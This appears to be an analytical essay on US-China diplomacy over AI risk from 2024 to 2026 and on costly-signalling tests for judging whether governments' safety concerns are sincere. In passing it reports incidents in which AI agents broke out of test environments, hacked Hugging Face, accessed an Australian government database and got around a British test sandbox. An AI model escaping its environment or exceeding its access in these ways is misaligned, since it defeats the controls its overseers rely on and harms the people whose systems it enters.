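Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the best-known opposing case. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian ones would continue and could gain overwhelming military power. He raised the danger of falling behind again in a September 2026 statement on slowing development. On this view, a careful country that loses the race still faces the risk, because a less careful one controls the technology.

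Amodei's essay proposed denying chips to authoritarian states so that democracies gain a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. This ties export controls to safety at home, and outsiders can check whether companies use the time that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are 8 months ahead and chip controls raise this to 14. They could use the extra 6 months for testing and still be as far ahead as before. If they use them to extend their lead instead, the controls have slowed China without making American models any safer.

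The American chip rules do not require developers to use the time gained for safety work, and those who warn of falling behind seldom specify how large a lead would be enough to slow down. Without such a figure, they can make the same argument against slowing down whether the lead is 8 months or 14. Amodei's proposal would also benefit the company he runs, which competes with Chinese developers, although he may still be right.

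The country that is behind can reason this way too. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model have worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

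## What the United States and China have said to each other about AI risk

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI while restricting each other's access to technology. Diplomats and security officials began these talks in 2024, and trade negotiators took up the subject in September 2026. After a meeting, each government issues its own summary, called a readout, and the two often emphasize different points.

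### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one.

According to the American readout, the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety, and the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, China said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government's readout included the other's complaint.

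The two governments reached no agreement. American officials had said beforehand that they expected no concrete results and that export controls were not open to negotiation. Both sides wanted to discuss the risks of AI, but China also wanted to discuss restrictions on who could have it. The American readout mentioned misuse of AI without specifying what kind. That August, the two governments discussed holding a second round, but they did not hold one before Biden left office.

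### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments' readouts are nearly identical on these points, so officials had probably agreed on the wording in advance.

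The statement did not define human control or provide for verification. It also required almost no concession from either side, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, so it is weak evidence of how worried either government was. Still, it was a rare point of nuclear agreement, coming four months after China suspended separate arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

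### Trump and Xi before September 2026

AI was a minor topic in the first US-China meetings of President Trump's second term. After he and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese readout listed AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation. The White House fact sheet covered rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans, but not AI.

The weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies that had supplied satellite images to Iran, along with the White House memo accusing Chinese entities of copying American models. The two presidents still agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

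It is less clear what they agreed on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings, but does not attribute it to either one. The first known follow-up talks took place in September.

### AI enters the trade talks

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. China Daily's report of the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about economic and trade issues and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain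 close communication* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but this was their first dialogue on it run by trade officials.

The American side was more specific. It proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Neither government published what China asked for in return. Chinese officials probably brought up chips during the trade negotiation, but their brief accounts don't mention chips.

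### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Three days later, both governments presented their views on AI to the UN Security Council. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting, the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes two incidents that made the subject urgent. In July, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

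President Trump had already dismissed the alarm in a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people who now expect AI to "kill us all" are the same ones who said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He was referring to a 2018 UN report on the dangers of long-term warming beyond 1.5 degrees. Even if that report had been wrong, its error would not be evidence about whether AI agents can escape a test environment, as OpenAI's had done two months earlier.

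Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more careful case to the Council. He said the United States was taking steps to keep progress safe and responsible, and saw no reason to pause development or confine it within new global structures, according to *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a report by Türkiye's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. He wanted countries to build their own ability to understand and use AI. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

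Kratsios had taken the same position a year earlier at the Council's AI debate, where he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The incidents of summer 2026 had not changed the American position on global governance, although they probably helped persuade Washington that it needed a way to contact Beijing.

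China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked states to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI risks, and to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. He called for caution with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and said that humans must always make the final decision, Xinhua reported. But he also repeated China's complaint about monopolies and exclusive groups in technology. He said such groups force countries to take sides and help a few big powers seek digital hegemony, according to a state television report carried by the Chinese portal Sina.

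Fu used the same speech to warn about AI and to attack export controls that were plainly American. The two arguments are partly compatible, since a government can fear criminals with AI and still think ordinary Chinese companies should be able to buy chips. But Fu also encouraged countries to keep releasing open models, which is harder to reconcile with the warning because criminals can download them too.

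Russia agreed with parts of both positions. Xinhua reported that the Russian delegate, like China, called human control the first requirement for reducing risk, but said each state should decide on the controls for itself. Nearly any government can support the principle of "human control" if it can decide what that requires.

The invited experts and executives made more specific proposals. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for fast, accurate reporting and classification of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Kratsios's argument against global governance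 doesn't really apply to Amodei's proposal, since states could agree to such a ban without giving any international body control over AI.

### The Washington summit, 24–25 September

Xi arrived in Washington on the day of the Council meeting. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he said in his opening remarks at the summit that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and always keep it under human control. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

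Both governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. They also announced faster work on crisis communications between their militaries. China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on these military communications, but its one-page readout gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

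The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the dialogue also covers today's systems. The agreement has had little visible effect in China, where official reports in November still used "artificial intelligence" when relaying remarks by Xi and Fu.

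The White House fact sheet does not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other. The events of that summer show how much depends on this:

- OpenAI's agents attacked an American company. If only incidents that cross a border count, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing.
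- Another agent accessed an Australian database. Australia has no place in the channel, and China had no obvious claim to a warning.
- American officials say that attackers are using Chinese models to break into computers. China might call this a crime by the user and not an AI incident at all.

The American proposal in New York would have limited alerts to threats to national security. That limit is still loose, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security, and a government that has just lost control of a model may be slow to decide that its rival should know.

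Kratsios set out the limits of the new dialogue in a post on X that Stan quotes. He wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on the subject, but he repeated his warning about drifting into governance and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The distinction makes sense, because a dialogue lets each side keep its own rules and leave when it likes, whereas governance would mean rules that others could hold it to. The United States had therefore agreed to talk and to give warnings, but had not accepted any limit on what American companies build.

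### The November round

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun "important work" by setting up the dialogue. He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The channel was apparently still unfinished seven weeks after the summit.

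Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. They may have met privately, or treated the leaders' conversation that month as the promised exchange. On the trade side of the September agreement, China's commerce ministry did announce that the Board of Trade, a body for managing trade between the two countries, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

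### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

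The Chinese account, Xinhua's report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention this agreement. According to the report, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control, and Trump called for closer cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Neither president mentions weapons or military decisions in the report.

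Xi could easily have agreed in private to something like the pledge Treasury Secretary Bessent described, since Fu had told the Security Council in September that humans must keep the final decision on military AI. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' readouts in almost the same words, while the evidence for this pledge is a television interview with Bessent. China can therefore later deny that it agreed to anything so specific.

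Bessent's two sentences also promise different things. The table compares them with the Lima statement and Xi's general principle, in three imagined cases.

| Wording | AI starts a nuclear strike | AI starts a conventional offensive | A general starts an offensive in which munitions choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024: human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Ruled out | Not covered | Not covered |
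| Xi, 2026: AI always under human control | Ruled out | Ruled out | Depends on what "control" means |
| Bessent: humans involved in any military decision AI makes | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out, if choosing a target is a military decision |
| Bessent: no major operation launched without a human | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |

The last column matters most for autonomous weapons. Bessent's broader sentence would require a person to take part each time a munition selects a target, which would prohibit weapons that the United States is trying to build. The narrower one would prohibit almost nothing that either army is known to want, because generals still decide when to start offensives. Even the broader sentence requires only that a human be "involved", which need not mean checking each target.

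Two months earlier in Geneva, American diplomats had helped remove the provision on human review of targets. That fits the narrower sentence better, because a government that wanted people involved in every military decision would have had little reason to oppose the provision. Such a government might still have opposed it if it preferred a private understanding with China to a text negotiated with more than a hundred states.

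In the same interview, Bessent defended competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he considered the military agreement a separate matter. That view is right for a promise about who starts a war, because both sides give up about the same. It would be harder to maintain for a promise to slow down the development of new models, because whichever country was ahead would lose more.

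### Criticism of each other's military AI

American officials usually name China when they criticise its uses of AI, as they did in Geneva in 2024 and as Bessent did after Shenzhen. Chinese diplomats at the UN tend to state a principle without saying which country they are criticising.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Fu said at another Security Council debate that China opposed "using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states". According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he also warned against stretching the concept of national security and putting up technological barriers. In September he had opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate strikes on civilians. In Xinhua's reports, he does not name a country in either speech.

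Many listeners will have thought of the American war with Iran, in which American forces used a chatbot to help find targets. Because Fu named no country, states that depend on American protection can agree more easily. This also suits China, because a rule against violating other states' sovereignty applies to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as well, and China would rather not criticise Russia. The principle is sound, and the UN Charter already prohibits such attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI.

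Warmer relations between the presidents did little to soften these exchanges. In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and said the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge. Within a week, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and Fu complained again about technological barriers.

### What each position gains

Xi's call for human control is well received abroad. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, and the main concerns were control, accountability and fair access. China's position covers both control and access. *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024) reported that Fu told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI was not a cake for a small group of people. In May 2026 he told the group of countries that China and Zambia had set up at the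 UN that global governance of AI had to keep pace with the technology (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). He also used the September meeting to invite more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

China also gains from the contrast with Trump. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that global regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. The headline of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) goes on to draw this contrast, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) draws much the same one. Xi got this coverage without committing China to anything, because he proposed no rule to go with his call for cooperation.

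At home, the meetings let Xi appear as a leader whom the American president treats as an equal. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in November, which he had never done for a foreign leader. A channel for AI incidents adds to that impression because it is easily compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The United States makes a different offer to other countries. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. He used the term to mean the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he asked them to see AI as a source of growth and not mainly as something to restrict. This could appeal to a country that wants American investment and finds regulation burdensome, but it offers less to a country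 such as Australia, which has just found a foreign company's AI agent in a government database.

Trump's supporters are a more natural audience for the attack on "globalist" schemes. He presented UN oversight of AI as a repeat of the climate debate, where many of them already distrust international bodies. AI companies that fear foreign regulation also benefit, although Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for more international cooperation than Kratsios would accept.

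Rejecting all contact with China would have been harder to defend at home than agreeing to a dialogue. ABC News reported growing public concern about catastrophic AI risks in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety. The administration can use the dialogue to tell worried voters that it is acting, while Kratsios assures critics of global governance that nothing binding will come of it. The same deal would also suit an administration that was worried about incidents and disliked the UN, so the domestic benefits do not show that the worry is insincere.

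Both positions leave third countries with little influence over the channel. China calls the UN the main forum for governing AI, but it negotiated the incident channel with Washington alone. A fast link between the two countries with the most capable models doesn't need to include every UN member. However, an AI agent that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory may do damage in a third country, and nothing published about the channel provides for notifying that country.

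### Why it matters that trade officials run the talks

Trade officials have some advantages over the diplomats who met in Geneva in 2024. The Geneva dialogue ended after one session. The trade consultations had reached their eighth round by September 2026, and they are likely to continue because both economies depend on them. Bessent and He Lifeng also report to presidents who follow the trade talks closely, so they can get decisions quickly. When they have concessions to exchange, they can offer them in the same talks.

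The drawback is that AI safety becomes one of many things the two governments can bargain over. At the September summit they also extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and announced Chinese purchases of American coal. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may stop too, even though a tariff dispute doesn't make an AI accident less likely. China stopped its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over a similarly unrelated dispute.

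Talks about AI risk are now more closely tied to chip controls. In 2024 the Americans kept export controls out of the discussion. In 2026 the officials who negotiate about AI incidents also negotiate about trade, and Bessent moved in one interview from the military pledge to the chips that China may buy. Washington tightened Chinese access to rented chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. China could now offer cooperation on safety in return for looser controls, or withhold it in protest. Neither government has publicly made the incident channel depend on a concession on another issue. If one does, that will be good evidence that it values the channel more for bargaining than for protection.

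Expertise is also a problem, because neither the Treasury nor the Chinese officials who handle tariffs command nuclear forces or test frontier models. Specialists from other agencies can join the talks, but a pledge about military operations means more when defence ministries have helped to write it. The two militaries handle the memorandum on crisis communications, and the published summaries do not connect it to the AI channel. An attack by an AI system on a military network could plausibly fall under both arrangements or neither.

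Trade officials also have easier work. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI and export controls, and that both governments might want quick results. By 19 November the Board of Trade was already planning the first meeting of its agriculture working group.

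## How to tell sincere concern from instrumental use

Bessent's pledge about military decisions and Xi's principle of human control required neither man to give anything up. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can be true, and it is often worth believing when both sides want the same thing. For example, two governments that want to avoid an accidental war have no reason to lie about which number to call in a crisis. But a government that gains from looking worried about AI will say the same things whether or not it is worried, so observers need evidence that is harder to fake.

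### Costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. An index is an act or fact that observers believe a deceiver could not easily produce, because it depends on what the state really intends or can do. Later writers use "costly signal" for something close to an index.

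*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two main ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although doing so makes war more likely. Fearon left open why real leaders sometimes bluff.

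Unlike most leaders in a crisis, a government that proposes limits on AI more often wants to look trustworthy than determined. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions at the end of the Cold War included cutting 500,000 troops without asking for matching cuts. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's predictions in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects, though the participants faced much lower stakes than governments do.

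A concession is convincing evidence of sincere concern when it gives up more than a hostile state could later gain by exploiting the trust it had won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concession reduces a state's security by 3 units. If a hostile state could later gain only 2 units, it would lose overall by pretending, so the concession is convincing. If it could gain 10, it would gain overall, and the same concession proves little.

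Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think powerful AI could create the second situation. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. If AI gave one country overwhelming power, that country could take far more than almost anything it had given up earlier. They call this the power shift problem. They don't assume that AI will give any country such power, and they think reassurance is easier if adversaries also doubt that it will.

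*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied costly signaling theory to AI. It used the four mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

| Mechanism | When the state pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public promises to test models |
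| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | More interpretable models |

Some of these examples are weaker evidence of sincere concern than they appear. The United States reversed its vote on military AI within a year and seems to have faced few consequences, so a General Assembly vote doesn't constrain a government much. An army that cared only about winning would also have reason to build expensive testing facilities, because it would want to know whether its weapons work.

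Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state's signal is credible when sending it would harm a dishonest state's interests, whether or not it would harm an honest one's. If both kinds of state would make the same sacrifice, observers can't use it to tell them apart.

### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. The numbers in this example are invented. A state is "sincere" here if it would want a rule even if the rule had no effect on its rival, and "instrumental" if it would not. Governments usually have mixed motives, so these labels are a simplification.

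An observer starts by giving a state a 50% chance of being sincere. The state then endorses a ban on some kind of weapon. A sincere state would do this 90% of the time, but an instrumental one would do it 70% of the time, because endorsement is popular and commits it to little. The observer's new estimate is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

Next the state agrees to let foreign inspectors check that it is keeping the ban. A sincere state would agree 60% of the time and an instrumental one only 10%. Starting from 56.25%, the estimate becomes

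(0.5625 × 0.6) / (0.5625 × 0.6 + 0.4375 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

The endorsement barely changed the estimate because the two kinds of state were almost equally likely to give it. Accepting inspection is much better evidence, even though sincere states do it less often than they endorse bans, because they are six times as likely as instrumental states to accept. If the state had refused inspection, the estimate would have fallen to about 36%.

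When a state repeats a statement that requires little sacrifice, the repetition adds almost no evidence that the state is sincere. A state that endorses a ban in March for its own advantage will very probably endorse it again in September for the same reason. An observer who mistakenly counted ten endorsements as ten separate pieces of evidence would end up more than 90% sure that the state was sincere.

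The percentages are hard to choose. If an observer thinks an instrumental state could hide its forbidden weapons from inspectors, and would therefore accept inspection half the time, acceptance raises the estimated probability that the state is sincere only to about 61%. Two analysts who reason correctly about the same act can still disagree because they chose different percentages.

### Six tests

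The theory suggests six questions to ask about a government that warns of a danger from AI. Each can give the wrong answer.

1. Does the state accept equal costs? In the earlier payoff model, support for a rule that mostly burdens a rival was weak evidence of concern. The test misleads when a rule costs everyone almost nothing, as when states promise not to do something none of them intended to do.
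2. Does it bind itself at home? A domestic law restrains a state without restraining its rival, so the state gives something up for whatever safety it expects. But governments also regulate AI to control their citizens or protect favoured companies, and the law may exempt the army.
3. Does it say the same to domestic readers? Ministers' private papers revealed the motives behind Russia's peace circular of 1898. The nearest substitute today is what officials and officers publish in their own language, which is less revealing if they expect foreigners to read it.
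4. Does its position survive a change in its relative strength or its government? The United States favoured abolishing submarines after the First World War, then defended them once it saw Japan as its likely enemy. Such a change can show that the earlier concern was shallow. It can also be an honest response to a new danger, as Finland said of its departure from the landmine treaty.
5. Does it accept verification? A state that plans to cheat has the most to fear from inspectors. However, an honest state may refuse because inspectors who study a targeting system can learn how to fool it, and any state can welcome inspectors who are looking for a weapon it doesn't have.
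6. Does it respond to a concession? A state worried about a shared danger has reason to answer a rival's restraint with some of its own, whereas one seeking advantage can keep what it was given and ask for more. The answer is hard to read if the concession was trivial, or if the response was really payment for something else, such as a lower tariff.

### What Chinese authors tell Chinese readers

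*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* offers the most systematic evidence for the third test. It examined every article in China's largest academic database whose title contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". The 140 articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Most of their authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, many of them at military institutes.

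The writers in the study overwhelmingly wanted China to adopt military AI quickly, mainly because of the United States. Ninety of the articles mentioned it, and its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined. Interest grew after late 2014, when the Pentagon announced a strategy of using new technology to keep its lead, and again in 2016, when a Google program beat a top Go player. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up, "because war may not give you time". Li Hao and Du Yanbo cautioned that hasty adoption could bring inefficiency and disorder, but the study found such caution rare.

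These articles fit the view that China defined its proposed ban narrowly to protect its own programmes, since strategists who feel this far behind would not want to give up useful weapons. The articles do not show that China's diplomats were lying about the danger, because people can fear a technology and also fear being without it. The study does not report any author recommending arms control as a way to slow the Americans down, although it was not looking for such recommendations.

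The method also over-represents enthusiasts, because people who write about making an army "intelligent" mostly believe in doing so. It could easily miss an article about the law on autonomous weapons, whose title might not contain those two words. The articles are not official policy, and they date from no later than 2022, before most of the debate about frontier AI.

That debate has since reached the Communist Party's own publications. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, put online *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that algorithmic errors in military AI could escalate a conflict quickly, and that existing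 international law is poorly suited to restraining autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia had been arguing in Geneva that existing law is suited to that task.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. It also notes that Qing Yuan did not call for slowing down.

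The essay also has an obvious diplomatic use. Qing Yuan accused "certain countries", which in context means mainly the United States, of stretching the idea of security, imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs. In the closing part, which *Qiushi*'s website also published separately on 27 November, Qing Yuan proposed red lines that AI must not cross, but wanted cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those projects might build trust, but they would do little about a model that escapes human control.

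Sheehan's reading is still reasonable, because the warning about AI does not depend on the complaint about American chip controls. A writer who wanted only to attack the controls had no need to tell party officials that AI could end humanity. That claim even makes the controls harder to attack, since a more dangerous technology gives more reason to restrict who can have it.

An earlier article on the same website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), connected danger and blame much more closely. It discussed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, described loss of control as a real risk, quoted experts on both sides, and then blamed the lax American approach to safety. The warning was sound, since the incident had happened, but the explanation looked less complete a month later, when a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the limits of a British government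 test environment.

Chinese commentators treat American safety arguments as instrumental, just as many Americans treat Chinese ones. In September, China rejected Silicon Valley's talk of extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), and the Global Times described Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as a Cold War tactic. The Chinese newspaper's suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic's chief executive had also proposed denying chips to China.

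### What the two governments require at home

Chinese regulators took the risk of losing control of AI seriously before the incidents of 2026. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces this concern to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes a newer version, which warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

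These frameworks are guidance, but more specific rules are starting to follow. In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, said in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

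Rules of this kind are better evidence than speeches because they mainly burden Chinese companies rather than American ones. They are not conclusive, since a government that wants to control what its citizens read and say also has reason to control AI agents. Sun's announcement is weaker evidence because it was about research, not a law, and was made at a UN meeting. The evidence has a larger gap on military AI, because the published rules come from a civilian regulator and cover civilian products. They support the view that Beijing worries about frontier AI, but they do not show that it worries about autonomous weapons.

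American evidence is almost the reverse, because the United States has a published rule for weapons but little law for frontier models. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) notes that the Pentagon's weapons directive went more than ten years without a major update until January 2023. By then it had lasted through three presidencies, which is good evidence that American officers and officials wanted some limits for their own reasons. But the directive is only departmental policy, so a president can have it rewritten, as Trump has ordered. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that it also doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a human commander.

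A law would bind future administrations more firmly. In a defence act signed in December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. For other weapons, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, was still asking Congress in April to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. It noted that the Pentagon's leadership meanwhile wanted to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

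The heads of the three leading American AI companies published proposals for governing frontier AI in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory outside testing of powerful models, modeled on aviation safety. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes the American system as a mix of executive power and company plans, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". A company's proposal is weak evidence of what the government wants, and a president can undo an executive measure as quickly as it was made.

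The administration has nevertheless taken steps that do some harm to American interests. It asked Anthropic to temporarily bar foreign users from two models, which meant turning away paying customers in friendly countries. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the hacking abilities of one Anthropic model, Mythos, frightened officials into opening a dialogue with China. If so, they were reacting to an American product, which a wish to hold China back does not explain very well.

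### The tests applied to three governments

The table combines this evidence with the record in Geneva, the General Assembly and the bilateral talks. "Missing" means the public record contains no clear answer.

| Test | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts equal costs | Only when they are low, as with the 2024 nuclear statement | The same statement; its proposed weapons ban would cost it very little | Missing |
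| Binds itself at home | Partly, through a weapons directive now under revision | Yes for companies; missing for the army | Missing for the army |
| Says the same to domestic readers | Mostly, though the president's remarks vary | Yes on loss of control; less so on military AI | Missing |
| Keeps its position when strength or government changes | No, on UN votes and declarations | Partly | Steady since 2017, but with no change of government |
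| Accepts verification | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Responds to a concession | No, in the General Assembly | Once, on nuclear weapons | Only after opponents had given up nearly everything |

The verification row is empty because none of the three has publicly offered to open its military AI to foreign inspectors, and their agreements do not require it. In the Bayesian example, accepting inspection was what changed the observer's mind. Most of the available evidence is of the weaker kind and does not justify 89% confidence in any conclusion.

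The United States does worst on the fourth test. It declined to sign the final document at a 2026 summit on responsible military AI, as Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*. It had endorsed the documents of the two previous summits under President Biden. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In most signalling models, a state's aims stay the same, but real governments replace the people who set them. A rival deciding whether to trust an American promise has to judge whether this president means it and whether the next one will.

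American officials have been fairly consistent between audiences, telling both Americans and foreigners that they want to stay ahead in AI. The president has been less consistent. In September he mocked people who expect AI to kill everyone, and on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". He may have changed his mind or wanted to advertise a successful summit.

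The United States offers only weak evidence on the last test. In 2025 it rejected a milder resolution on autonomous weapons than the one it had accepted in 2024, but a different administration was in office.

China's clearest response to another state's restraint was the nuclear statement of 2024, which followed a similar Western promise and cost it little.

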